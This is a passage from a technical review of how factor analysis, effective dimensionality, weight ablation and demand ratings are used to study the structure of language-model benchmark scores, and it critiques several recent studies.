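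A common remedy is the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates the correlation between two continuous abilities, assuming each question records only whether an ability exceeds some threshold. In Sha and Zhao's data, it roughly halves the index. But it needs far more test-takers than many benchmarks have. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) covered 29 models and 428 questions, and the resulting correlation matrix was unsuitable for confirmatory factor analysis. Some models were also missing answers, mostly in particular subjects. According to the paper, counting these as wrong could create factors for those subjects.

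### The structured capabilities model

Kearns combined corrections for size and for the score scale in what he calls the structured capabilities model. It starts with a curve from item response theory:

s = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

Here s is a model's score on a task, θ is the model's ability, and c is the score expected from guessing, which is 1 divided by the number of options. β is the task's difficulty, and α sets how steeply the score rises with ability. The curve normally describes one question. Kearns applies it to the average score on a task by assuming that all the task's questions are equally difficult.

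Solving the equation for ability gives the transformation:

θ = β + (1/α) log((s − c)/(1 − s))

The fraction compares a model's lead over guessing with its distance from a perfect score. The values of α and β only stretch and shift each task's scale, which leaves correlations unchanged. Any change in the correlations therefore comes from taking the logarithm of the fraction.

The transformed scores then enter a factor model in which size predicts the factors:

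x′ = Lf + e

f = w log n + r

The list x′ contains one model's transformed scores, and L, f and e are the loadings, factors and errors from the ordinary factor model. The model has n parameters, and w contains one coefficient per factor, which measures how much that factor rises with size. The remainder r allows two models of the same size to have different abilities. Observational scaling laws also relate capabilities to scale, but they use principal components, which have no error term.

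The transformation works badly near the guessing level. Eight of the 19 tasks have only two options, and most tasks have 250 questions. About half of the models that guess on a two-option task will score 50% or less, where the logarithm is undefined. Kearns does not explain how he treated these scores.

Scores just above 50% on two-option tasks also cause problems. With 250 questions, going from 126 to 127 correct answers raises the logarithm by 0.70, while going from 187 to 188 raises it by 0.03. A little luck can therefore look like a large difference in ability between two weak models. *ProactBench* (2026) uses a smoothed version of a similar transformation, which keeps the results finite when a model passes all or none of its tests. Multiple-choice tasks would need a similar adjustment for scores at the guessing level.

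### What breaks up the dominant factor

Kearns fitted four models, one for each combination of including or omitting the transformation and model size. The shares in the table are percentages of the variance that the factors explain together.

| Scores | Size term | RMSEA | Shares of the largest factors | Variance in these factors explained by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 0.088 | 72%, 16% | 47%, 42% |
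| Raw | Yes | 0.089 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Transformed | No | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% | 53%, 37%, 39% |
| Transformed | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% | 38%, 55%, 42% |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the raw scores is a stand-in for model size, and that including size shows the factor to be an illusion. The table doesn't support this. Transforming the scores breaks up the dominant factor even without a size term, and adding size then barely changes the shares. The shares for raw scores with a size term would test Kearns's claim most directly.

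Parameter count also explains less than half of the variance in the dominant factor. The factors in the full model still correlate with size about as closely as before. This is expected, because the size term uses size to predict the factors instead of removing it from them.

Kearns's strongest evidence for including size is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. Adding size lowers the AIC for the transformed scores from 222,038 to 218,743. Size therefore helps predict the scores, but it would help just as much if the dominant factor were a real general ability that larger models had more of.

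Measures of absolute fit get slightly worse when size is added, with the chi-square rising from 1,547 to 2,127. The model lets size affect tasks only through the five factors, so it has to reproduce 14 more relationships without a separate parameter for each. The worse fit suggests that some tasks depend on size in ways the factors don't capture.

Rotation could explain some of the difference between the raw and transformed results. In the six-task example, varimax alone lowered the larger factor's share of the shared variance from 88% to 50%. Kearns does not say which rotation he used. His factors may also correlate, and if they do, their squared loadings do not divide the variance cleanly between them. The drop from 72% to 41% is therefore weak evidence that a general ability is absent. The correlations between the three factors would be more informative, because high correlations would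 imply a general factor above them.

Kearns also considers Ilić and Gignac's general factor a stand-in for size. The same objection applies here, since size explains only 25% of the variance in that factor, according to his own summary of their study.

### The tasks on the three main factors

In the full model, Kearns describes three main groups of tasks:

- Counting objects, reading a table of penguins, working out dates, evaluating logical expressions and recommending films. Scores on this factor start to rise at the smallest model sizes.
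- Recognising sarcasm, choosing funny misspellings and judging what caused an event. Logical deduction and formal fallacies load more moderately. This factor rises at larger sizes.
- Working out when a person was free during the day, and tracking objects as people swap them. Mostly the largest models do well on this factor.

The order in which the groups rise suggests that they may differ mainly in difficulty, but the transformation still left three sizeable factors. If one ability and differences in difficulty explained all the scores, it should have merged the groups into one factor, as it does in the invented example. Either the tasks require partly different abilities, or the transformation fails for real scores, perhaps because so many models are close to guessing on the hard tasks.

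The third group has the best support. A similar group forms the second-largest factor in the raw scores, so the grouping does not depend on the transformation. Both of its tasks require a model to track a changing situation over several steps, which makes a shared skill plausible. The other two groups are harder to interpret, since film recommendations have little obvious connection with logical expressions.

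### Predicting a task left out of the analysis

Kearns also tested whether his factors predict new tasks. He left out one task at a time and estimated the factors from the other 18. He then used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to relate the factors to the omitted task, and predicted the top 20%'s scores on it. He compared these predictions with ones based on five principal components, as in observational scaling laws, and ones based on model size alone.

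| Method | Average squared error for the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

Both the factors and the components predict much better than size, which is further evidence that they measure more than parameter count. The difference between the factors and the components is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). Kearns's test does not account for both methods predicting the same 19 tasks. A paired test on his published errors is more sensitive, but its p-value of about 0.18 is still not significant.

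The factors did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, but one task, Temporal Sequences, accounts for about 70% of the average improvement. Without it, the errors are 0.89 for the factors and 0.99 for the components. Kearns extracted the components from raw scores and the factors from transformed ones, so any real advantage could come from the transformation rather than from the error terms or the size term.

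### A correlation that changes sign

Sha and Zhao found that the choice of models can reverse the correlation between two benchmarks. Across all 4,576 models on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, MATH (competition problems) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) have a rank correlation of about +0.50. Among 188 models with public scores on individual subtasks, the correlation is −0.64. Well-known models are more common in this smaller set than on the full leaderboard.

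Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal mainly to size and call it a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Six invented models show how this works:

| Model | MATH | MuSR |
|---|---|---|
| Small A | 5 | 14 |
| Small B | 10 | 10 |
| Small C | 15 | 6 |
| Large A | 35 | 20 |
| Large B | 40 | 16 |
| Large C | 45 | 12 |

MATH and MuSR scores have a correlation of −1 within each size group, but +0.46 across all six models, because the large models average higher on both benchmarks. Subtracting each group's average removes the effect of size and returns the correlation across all six models to −1.

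The leaderboard data differ from this example. When Sha and Zhao controlled for size in 3,502 models with known parameter counts, the correlation fell but stayed positive, at +0.32. In the smaller set it barely changed, from −0.635 to −0.625. They also report positive correlations in all seven leaderboard subsets they checked, some of which were size groups. Size therefore explains some of the positive correlation in the full data, but not the change of sign.

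The selection of the 188 models is a more likely cause of the negative correlation. Sha and Zhao suggest that selection or differences in training contribute to it. If models become well known partly through a high overall score, a model with a weak MATH score needs strong scores elsewhere to be included. Among models with similar totals, high scores on one benchmark then tend to go with low scores on another. Developers who concentrate on mathematics could add to the effect.

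Differences in model size can nevertheless hide a trade-off between benchmarks. Among the 188 models, IFEval and MuSR scores correlate at −0.31, and at −0.61 after controlling for size. The correlation between MATH and MuSR also varies with size. It is −0.68 among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 among 50 larger models.

If MATH and MuSR both load positively on a single general factor, that factor implies a positive correlation between them. Such a factor could describe the full leaderboard, but it cannot account for the correlation of −0.64 among the 188 selected models.

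## Whether the factors return in other samples and with other methods

A factor that reflects a lasting difference between language models should reappear when the data or the method changes. Researchers have checked this by refitting an analysis to part of the same sample, applying another method to the same scores, and looking at new models or tasks. Many factors reappear within their original sample, but evidence from new models and tasks is rare and much less favourable.

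### What researchers have checked

| Analysis | Newest models | Part of the same sample | Another method | New models or tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Early 2023 | Not reported | Nearly the same three groups | None |
| Ilić and Gignac | Mid-2024 at the latest | Similar results in larger, overlapping samples | Number of factors depends on the test | None |
| Ruan and colleagues | Early 2024 | Not reported | Different but interpretable components | Similar components in instruction-tuned models |
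| Maimon and colleagues | March 2025 | Same eight-dimensional space | Limited agreement | Larger errors for newer models |
| Jin and colleagues | March 2025 at the latest | Similar components for five of eight base models | Not reported | Top factor changed with two added base models |
| Sha and Zhao, BigCodeBench | 2025 | Two components recur | Not reported | None |

The HELM factors change least when the method changes. The Bayesian analysis assigned 26 tasks to factors, and all except Dyck also have their highest loading on the same factor under maximum likelihood. The eight factors of Maimon and colleagues are less consistent across methods. Their congruence with principal components ranges from 0.29 to 0.93, and models' scores on matching dimensions correlate at only 0.49 to 0.73, although different rotations may explain some of the disagreement.

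None of these studies repeated the HELM analysis on the same tasks with new models, although Burnell and colleagues had called for this. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* followed their approach, using factor analysis on results from 156 models, and found a single factor. But none of its ten benchmarks is among the 27 HELM tasks, and none tests text prediction or summarisation. The language modelling factor could not have appeared in these data, so the single factor is weak evidence against the original three.

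An exact repeat would also have become less informative over time, as newer models solved nearly all of the older tasks.

### Random halves of the models

Sha and Zhao split the 153 models tested on BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, into random halves 50 times and compared the components from the two halves. The average agreement was 0.86 for the first component, 0.69 for the second, and below 0.5 from the third onwards.

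Eight components were nevertheless larger than those in shuffled data. A component can exceed chance even when the data barely determine which tasks belong to it. This happens easily when neighbouring components are similar in size, because a small change in the sample can mix them. The third and fourth components in BigCodeBench explain 2.2% and 1.5% of the variance, so the halves may agree on the space that the smaller components span but not on the individual axes. Comparing the spaces from each half by principal angles would test this.

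The two halves share no models, so this test is harder than the one for the eight factors, where each subset contained 42 of the 60 models in the full sample. But a random split usually puts different versions of the same model in both halves, and these tend to pass the same tasks. Keeping all versions of a model in the same half would make the test stricter.

### Effective dimensions

The index of effective dimensions that Sha and Zhao use in *BenchScope* is a formula from physics, the participation ratio. They call it effective dimensionality (ED) and calculate it from the eigenvalues λ of a score matrix:

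ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_p)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_p²)

ED ranges from 1, for a single component, to p, for p equal ones.

The six-task example with reading and arithmetic has one eigenvalue of 4.4, one of 0.8 and four of 0.2. They add up to 6, and their squares add up to 20.16, so ED is 36/20.16 = 1.79. A table with only one ability can give almost the same ED, so this value doesn't show that there are two. If all six tasks correlated at 0.68, as the best one-factor model implies, the eigenvalues would be one of 4.4 and five of 0.32, and ED would be 1.81.

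The reason is clearer in another form of the equation. For standardised scores on p tasks,

ED = p / (1 + (p − 1)q)

where q is the average squared correlation between different tasks. ED therefore depends on how strong the correlations are overall, and not on which tasks correlate with which. Factor analysis relies on exactly the information that ED leaves out.

ED is 1.66 for the six average scores on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard across 4,576 models, and ranges from 1.49 to 2.20 across seven subsets of models. Sha and Zhao conclude that the leaderboard behaves as if it had roughly two dimensions. However, as the example shows, a single factor plus variance unique to each benchmark could produce the same ED.

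The checks on individual benchmarks are more informative. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro have a rank correlation of 0.96, which stays between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subsets, including the Qwen and Llama families and several size groups. Few relationships between benchmarks have held up in so many groups of models. Removing MMLU-Pro changes ED by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval changes it by 0.30, the largest change for any benchmark. This fits the evidence that instruction following is partly separate on this leaderboard.

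### The random baseline and 22 benchmarks

Even random scores have a limited ED, because a finite number of models can differ in only so many ways. For T tasks and N models with no shared structure, it is about

TN / (T + N)

Sha and Zhao compared this baseline with the observed value for 22 benchmarks, seven of which are in the table. Most rows use pass-or-fail results on individual questions, but the Open LLM Leaderboard row uses benchmark averages and the BIG-Bench Hard row uses subtask scores.

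| Benchmark | Tasks × models | ED | Random baseline | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 1,140 × 153 | 28.9 | 134.9 | 16.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 500 × 134 | 7.9 | 105.7 | 34.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 12,257 × 47 | 6.8 | 46.8 | 36.4% |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 494 × 195 | 5.9 | 139.8 | 33.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 24 × 188 | 4.4 | 21.3 | 41.8% |
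| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 × 4,576 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 75.6% |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1,000 × 109 | 1.5 | 98.3 | 81.0% |

All 22 benchmarks have an ED below their baselines, so their scores contain shared structure. But ED adds little information beyond the first component's share, because that share dominates the formula. For the leaderboard, the share alone gives 1/0.756² = 1.75, close to the reported value.

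BFCL's ED of 1.5 across 1,000 questions implies that results on a typical pair of questions correlate at about 0.8, which is unusually high for single pass-or-fail results. The average in SWE-bench is 0.27. Some models may fail almost every BFCL question because they write function calls in an invalid format, in which case the first component would partly measure formatting.

Sample size also affects ED. With only 10 models, ED for BigCodeBench falls from 29 to 7, largely because with so few models even random data would give no more than about 10. To make the comparison fairer, Sha and Zhao reduced six benchmarks to 300 tasks and 50 models each. ED was then 19.7 for BigCodeBench, 7.5 for SWE-bench and 1.5 for BFCL, and the order of the benchmarks did not change.

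Sha and Zhao call ED an upper bound because noise in pass-or-fail results creates many small eigenvalues, which raise ED without reflecting any additional ability. This is a reasonable warning against reading an ED of 29 as 29 skills, but ED isn't a strict upper bound. The six-task example has two abilities and an ED of 1.79. A dominant general factor can push ED below the true number of factors. This may have happened with BFCL, where one table in the paper reports three dimensions from parallel analysis, though another passage reports only one dimension.

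### Individual questions instead of averages

Analysing individual questions instead of subject averages can change the apparent number of dimensions a great deal. Sha and Zhao report an ED of 1.1 for MMLU-Pro using one average score for each of its 14 subjects. The average rank correlation between subjects is 0.95, and mathematics and physics correlate at 0.99. The second form of the equation gives the same ED, since 14/(1 + 13 × 0.95²) = 1.1. With individual questions, ED is 6.8 for 47 models and 20.8 for a different set of 118 models.

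Much of this difference is noise. A single answer depends partly on luck and on details of the question, and averaging hundreds of answers cancels most of these effects. But averaging also hides any skill that only a few questions in each subject require. The true number of abilities is therefore almost certainly lower than the estimate from individual questions, though it could be higher than the estimate from averages.

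Averaging can also make a smaller component look more important. In BFCL, the second component explains 26% of the variance between category averages but only 5% between individual questions. One likely reason is that the analysis of averages counts all 20 categories equally, even if some contain few questions, while categories with many questions dominate the analysis of individual questions.

An item response model avoids some of these problems because it allows for chance variation in single answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found at least two safety dimensions in both benchmark-level estimates and 5,055 individual questions, so that result does not depend on averaging.

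*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) applies a similar model to questions from Metabench, a reduced set of questions from established benchmarks, and describes three factors that are stable across random splits of the data. They concern quantitative reasoning (GSM8K), everyday procedures (HellaSwag) and resistance to misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Each factor corresponds closely to one benchmark, so it may reflect that benchmark's format or scoring as well as a skill. Random splits cannot separate the two, because every split contains the same benchmarks.

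The paper also gives conditions under which varimax can recover the true axes instead of convenient ones. The factors must be independent, and models' scores on them must include more extreme values than a normal distribution would. Benchmark data often have extreme values, but independence is doubtful when most abilities rise together.

### The same tasks in different studies

Each team chooses its own factor names, so the names are a poor guide to whether a result recurs. Following the same tasks across studies is more reliable. The table gives loadings for the two largest sets of tasks and describes any other results.

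| Task | HELM, 29 models | Eight factors, 60 models | Other analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reasoning 0.96 | Domain knowledge 0.46, precision 0.39 | Shares a component with coding (Ruan and colleagues); quantitative reasoning (*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*) |
| BBQ | Reasoning 1.01 | Entailment and token bias 0.73 | Correlates at 0.85 with general reasoning (BenchMIRT) |
| TruthfulQA | Reasoning 1.03 | Truthful instruction generation 0.77 | Shares a factor with Do-Not-Answer (Fonseca Rivera and colleagues) |
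| HellaSwag | Comprehension 0.88 | General language understanding 0.79 | Correlates at 0.95 with WinoGrande (Ilić and Gignac) |
| XSum | Comprehension 0.91 | Document reading 0.86 | None |
| BLiMP | Language modelling 0.80 | Entailment and token bias 0.57 | None |

The HELM reasoning factor does not reappear among the eight factors in the larger study by Maimon and colleagues. GSM8K, BBQ and TruthfulQA all load on the HELM factor at 0.96 or more, but in the larger study each has its highest loading on a different factor. BBQ and TruthfulQA correlate at 0.96 in HELM, yet among the larger study's 60 models they load in opposite directions on the truthfulness factor (−0.32 and 0.77). The two mathematics sets, GSM8K and MATH, also correlate at 0.96 in HELM. Maimon and colleagues list both sets under only one factor, and the two loadings there, 0.39 and 0.49, account for a correlation of only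 0.19 (their product).

Sixteen tasks appear in both studies, not counting synthetic reasoning, which Maimon and colleagues describe as science problems rather than pattern puzzles. Thirteen of these belong fairly clearly to comprehension or reasoning in HELM. If each task goes with its highest loading in the larger study, the pairs compare as follows:

| Pair of tasks in HELM | Pairs | Still together among the eight factors |
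|---|---|---|
| Both comprehension | 21 | 5 (24%) |
| Both reasoning | 15 | 1 (7%) |
| One of each | 42 | 2 (5%) |

Eight factors will always separate more tasks than three, so the useful comparison is with the last row. Reasoning tasks stay together barely more often than tasks from different HELM factors. Comprehension tasks stay together clearly more often, and they split into sensible groups. XSum, CNN/DailyMail and QuAC's conversational questions form one group, HellaSwag and IMDB's film reviews form another, and BoolQ and OpenBookQA form a third.

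The group that includes XSum is the most convincing. The summarisation tasks stayed together even though HELM scored summaries with automatic measures and Maimon and colleagues used a language model as judge. Reading or summarising a supplied text may therefore be a recurring dimension, although XSum and CNN/DailyMail are so similar that they would probably correlate in any sample.

The two studies cannot show whether the language modelling factor recurs, because the larger study includes only one of its four main tasks, BLiMP. There, BLiMP shares an unusual factor with BBQ and MMLU. Maimon and colleagues name two early chat models, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Koala, as especially strong on it. In the revised paper, this factor's correlation with the Chatbot Arena ranking is −0.81, so the models that people prefer score lower on it. The researchers suggest that voters dislike cautious, formal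 answers.

That would not explain why MMLU, a set of exam questions, correlates at −0.12 with the Arena ranking, even though it tracks general ability in most other samples. The multiple-choice scores in this study may partly reflect how models handled the prompts. If so, the new positions of BBQ and BLiMP are weak evidence about the abilities those benchmarks require.

### Newer models and older factors

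Maimon and colleagues also tested whether their factors describe newer models. They estimated the factors from 48 older models and used them to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The average squared error was 0.10 for the older models and 0.32 to 0.42 for the newer ones. If the errors are in units of each task's variance, the factors leave about a tenth of the variation unexplained among older models and about a third or more among newer ones.

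Overfitting could explain part of the increase, since the earlier models helped to determine the factors. It is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the average error was also about 0.10 in a separate test that left out each of 20 models in turn. But that test may have been easier, because relatives of the omitted model often remained in the sample.

The larger errors for the newer models are evidence against the researchers' conclusion that these models have moved within the existing skill space and do not require new dimensions. If the newer models differed only in their values on the eight factors, the factors would still reproduce their scores well. The larger errors mean that the models differ in ways the factors do not cover, or that their scores contain more noise. Estimating factors from the newer models themselves would help to decide between these explanations, but 12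 models are far too few for 44 tasks.

### Why language models are not a random sample

Statistical tests such as parallel analysis treat each model as an independent case, but many entries on public leaderboards share a base model. In the causal analysis by Jin and colleagues, for example, any conclusion about how base models differ rests on only four cases.

Suppose a leaderboard has 4,500 models, 45 for each of 100 base models, and half of the variance on every task lies between base models. Chance correlations between unrelated tasks would be as large as in a sample of 4,500/(1 + 44 × 0.5²) = 375 independent models. With 19 tasks, the largest eigenvalue expected from noise would rise from about 1.14 to roughly 1.5. A small factor with an eigenvalue between these values could pass parallel analysis only because the test treated all 4,500 models as independent.

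If developers withhold weak models, the released ones differ less in general ability, which lowers correlations between benchmarks and makes specific factors look larger. Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting of commercial models has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, so released models' scores may also be incomplete.

Selecting models by their total score can create a similar problem. Sha and Zhao sorted the 4,576 leaderboard models by overall score and calculated ED for 500 neighbouring models at a time. ED fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among fairly strong ones, then rose to 2.52 near the top. They interpret the low value as a sign that the benchmarks correlate more positively among stronger models.

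This is hard to reconcile with how the models were selected, because the correlations between benchmarks cannot all be positive among models with nearly the same total score. ED uses squared correlations, so it treats a strong negative correlation the same as a strong positive one. The low value could therefore reflect a trade-off in which models that score higher on one group of benchmarks score lower on another. The loadings would show which explanation is right.

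The population of language models also changes quickly. According to Epoch AI data that Kearns presents, training compute has grown about tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017. The newest models in the HELM analysis are now more than three and a half years old. The eight-factor sample runs from the T0 models of 2021 to Command A of March 2025. The data in analyses of version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard also end in March 2025. Zhu's July 2026 snapshot is one of the few to include recent frontier models.

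The number of dimensions can change over time even if abilities have not merged or separated. In SWE-bench Verified, ED fell by 28% as the average success rate of agents rose from 25% to 66%. When Sha and Zhao looked only at the 70 tasks whose variance had changed by less than 20%, the decline disappeared. Many of the other tasks had probably become too easy to distinguish the newer agents from one another.

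## What the tasks on one factor have in common

A factor's name is a guess at why scores on its tasks rise and fall together. Calling a factor "reasoning" implies that its tasks require something that other tasks don't, and that a new task with the same requirement would also load on it. Scores alone cannot establish that models solve all these tasks by the same internal process, though readers may assume so from the name.

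Analysts usually name a factor after seeing its loadings, and Maimon and colleagues had language models suggest the names. Either way, the name is chosen to fit the tasks with high loadings, so testing it requires other tasks.

### Rival explanations of a factor

Tasks can share a factor for at least six reasons, which predict different patterns of loadings.

| What the tasks may share | Expected pattern | A case that fits |
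|---|---|---|
| Cognitive demand | Tasks load together despite different subjects, formats and scoring methods | BBQ, a test of social bias, correlates at 0.85 with general reasoning in BenchMIRT |
| Subject matter | Tasks on one subject load together, while tasks on other subjects in the same format do not | Two history exams needed a correlation of their own in Ilić and Gignac's model |
| Answer format or metric | Tasks load together whatever their content, and a task changes factor when its scoring changes | AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of eight safety benchmarks that use string matching, share a factor |
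| Difficulty | Loadings follow the tasks' average scores | Easy tasks on many subjects load on the first of Maimon and colleagues' eight factors |
| Length of text | Loadings rise with the amount of text a model has to read | SQuALity and QuALITY, which both use long texts, share the seventh of the eight factors |
| Training data and developers' priorities | The factor separates models by developer, training method or release date | Epoch AI's second component separates Claude models from OpenAI's |

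Most of these cases are less clear-cut than they look in the table. In BenchMIRT, the three benchmarks that correlate most strongly with general reasoning, MMLU-Pro, BBQ and WMDP, are all multiple choice. MATH and IFEval, which require written answers, correlate with it at only about 0.7. BBQ's correlation could therefore be partly due to its format as well as to reasoning. Length cannot fully explain the seventh factor, because short mathematics problems also load on it.

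A researcher can separate the effects of content and format by testing each kind of content in each format. Suppose an arithmetic test and a reading test each have a multiple-choice version and a written version. If content matters more, the two arithmetic versions will correlate more strongly with each other than with the reading test in the same format. If format matters more, each arithmetic version will correlate more strongly with the reading test in the same format. A researcher can study length in the same way, for example by adding irrelevant text to short questions. This method doesn't work for training data, because all versions of a test are run on the same models.

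### Topic and task structure

Benchmark designers often divide a test by topic, but Sha and Zhao found that this can add very few dimensions. The averages for MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, for example, have an effective dimensionality of only 1.1, so the choice of subject hardly affects how models rank. Sha and Zhao interpret the common dimension as general knowledge retrieval. This interpretation is doubtful because mathematics and physics questions also require calculation, and all 14 subjects share a multiple-choice format.

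The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) has 20 categories, but one component dominates the results on its individual questions. Sha and Zhao clustered the category averages and got seven groups. Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript form one group, with correlations of up to 0.84, and multi-turn conversations form another, so the grouping depends less on the programming language than on what the model has to do.

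One BFCL category, which tests whether a model recognises that none of the available functions is relevant, correlates negatively with most of the others. A model that calls functions too readily might do badly in this category but well in the others, so it may measure a model's tendency to call functions more than its skill.

Topic explains little within programming either. In BigCodeBench, tasks that use the same software libraries are hardly more likely to be passed by the same models (a correlation of 0.06). Library overlap, differences in difficulty and solution length together explain only 10.6% of the variation in the correlations between tasks.

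Sha and Zhao attribute the other 89% to the logical structure of the tasks, such as the algorithm a program needs, but they did not measure that structure. Some of the 89% must be noise, because with 153 models, chance correlations between unrelated tasks have a standard deviation of about 0.08, and the average size of the correlations in BigCodeBench is only 0.13.

Selecting the 100 tasks with the most similar results reduced the effective number of dimensions to about 10, compared with about 18 for tasks from a single library. This would happen whatever made the results similar, so it isn't evidence that structure in particular did.

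SWE-bench Verified is a more useful comparison. Its tasks all involve reading a bug report, finding the relevant code, editing it and testing the result. The average size of the correlations between its tasks is 0.27, about twice as high as in BigCodeBench, and Sha and Zhao attribute this to the shared routine. Their explanation is plausible, but the agents tested on SWE-bench may also differ more in overall ability, which would raise all the correlations. The evidence that topic doesn't explain which tasks group together is therefore considerably better than the evidence that structure does.

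### Removing the weights behind an ability

A more direct way to find out what a task requires is to damage a language model and see which scores fall. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They defined ten abilities based on research into human cognition, such as deductive reasoning and contextual recall, which means finding details in a supplied text. Their method has four steps:

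1. Another language model, o4-mini, writes 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. Ten volunteers labelled a sample of these questions and chose the intended ability 92% of the time.
2. The researchers estimate how important each of the model's weights is for those questions. The importance of a weight θ is the size of θ × ∂L/∂θ, where L is the model's error on the questions. This approximates how much the error would change if the weight were zero.
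3. They set the most important 1.024% of weights to zero, using only the feed-forward layers. Removing attention weights as well, which combine information from different parts of a text, made the model incoherent.
4. They test the damaged model on ten benchmarks and repeat the process for the other abilities.

The result is an Ability Impact Score for each ability and benchmark:

impact = (P − Pₐ) / (P − P_chance)

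P is the original score, Pₐ is the score after removing the weights for ability a, and P_chance is the score from guessing. If a model's score on a four-option test falls from 65% to 61%, the impact is 4/40 = 0.10.

Surprisingly, long-term knowledge has the highest impact of the ten abilities on GSM8K (0.09), while quantitative reasoning ties for sixth (0.06). Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks require a mixture of abilities and that their usual labels are incomplete.

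The profiles can also be compared with factor analysis results. The last column below gives the correlation between two benchmarks' impact scores across the ten abilities, calculated from the published scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Pair of benchmarks | Relation in other evidence | Correlation between profiles |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval and MBPP | Both test short Python programs | 0.56 |
| HellaSwag and WinoGrande | Scores correlate at 0.95 across 591 models | 0.24 |
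| GSM8K and HumanEval | Share a component across 77 base models | 0.03 |
| CommonsenseQA and NQ-Open | Both usually count as knowledge tests | −0.42 |

The coding benchmarks have fairly similar profiles, as we would expect if they share a coding factor. The profiles of GSM8K and HumanEval are nearly unrelated, although Ruan and colleagues found that both benchmarks load on the same component. But with only ten abilities, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in absolute value to be statistically significant, and none of these correlations does.

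Kim and colleagues emphasise the contrast between CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, and NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without options. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 77.1% on CommonsenseQA and 17.9% on NQ-Open, but this could simply be because NQ-Open is harder. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct provides stronger evidence that the tests measure separate abilities, since it does better than Llama on CommonsenseQA (82.7%) and worse on NQ-Open (4.7%). Two models are still far too few to establish this.

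The impact scores themselves are open to doubt. The paper reports no comparison with removing the same number of random weights, so some of the losses may reflect general damage. All the questions used to find the weights are multiple choice, so some of them may help with that format rather than with the intended ability. The published numbers also conflict. Removing the contextual-recall weights lowers accuracy on NQ-Open from 17.9% to 12.0%, which should give an impact of 0.33, but the table of impact scores lists 0.09.

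Kim and colleagues cite an average similarity of 0.64 as evidence that the three models' profiles are broadly consistent. Under the paper's formula, however, two profiles of ten random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an average similarity of about 0.85. The method is promising because it changes something inside a model, but these profiles are weak evidence about what any particular benchmark requires.

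### Rating the demands of each question

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) instead rates the questions themselves, using a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). The method rates 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. Eleven of the scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge.

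The other two scales rate features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. The first rates how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised familiar ones. The second, volume, rates how much material the question combines. For example, ten simple sums are harder to get right than one but don't require better arithmetic. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

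GPT-4o assigns the ratings using written descriptions of each level. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with a consensus of human annotators (an average agreement index of 0.86, where 0.7 counts as good).

The researchers measure a language model's ability on one scale using only questions that are no more demanding on any other scale. They fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand and define its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.

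The calculation uses only that model's answers, so adding other models to the sample cannot change the result, although it can in factor analysis. The abilities are not completely separate, though. A question at level 4 for natural science may also be at level 4 for logical reasoning, and a model that fails because of the reasoning will seem to know less science.

In ADeLe, Zhou and colleagues treat two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks would require a high level of one but not the other, even if the two always rise together in current models. Factor analysis, by contrast, cannot separate abilities that always rise together.

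The two approaches agree most closely on the difference between knowledge and reasoning. Among the 15 models in the ADeLe study, knowledge depends mostly on model size, while quantitative and logical reasoning are clearly better in models trained to work through a problem before answering. This fits the leaderboard data, where later training raised MATH scores far more than MMLU-Pro scores. Part of the gap in ADeLe may come from answer length, since the reasoning models could write about eight times as much as the others.

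ADeLe distinguishes between other tasks that factor analysis groups together. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B on four benchmarks that supposedly test mathematical reasoning.

| Benchmark | Demands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Low for reasoning (typically 2 for quantitative and 1 for logical) | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | Lower for reasoning than OlymMATH Hard, otherwise similar | 61.8% |
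| GPQA | Lower for reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but high for natural and applied science | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | Around 4, sometimes 5, for reasoning | 13.3% |

Accuracy on GPQA and OlymMATH Easy is nearly the same, but for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond and competition mathematics both load heavily on the same factor. These results are compatible because tasks with different demands still share a factor if the models that are better at one are usually better at the other.

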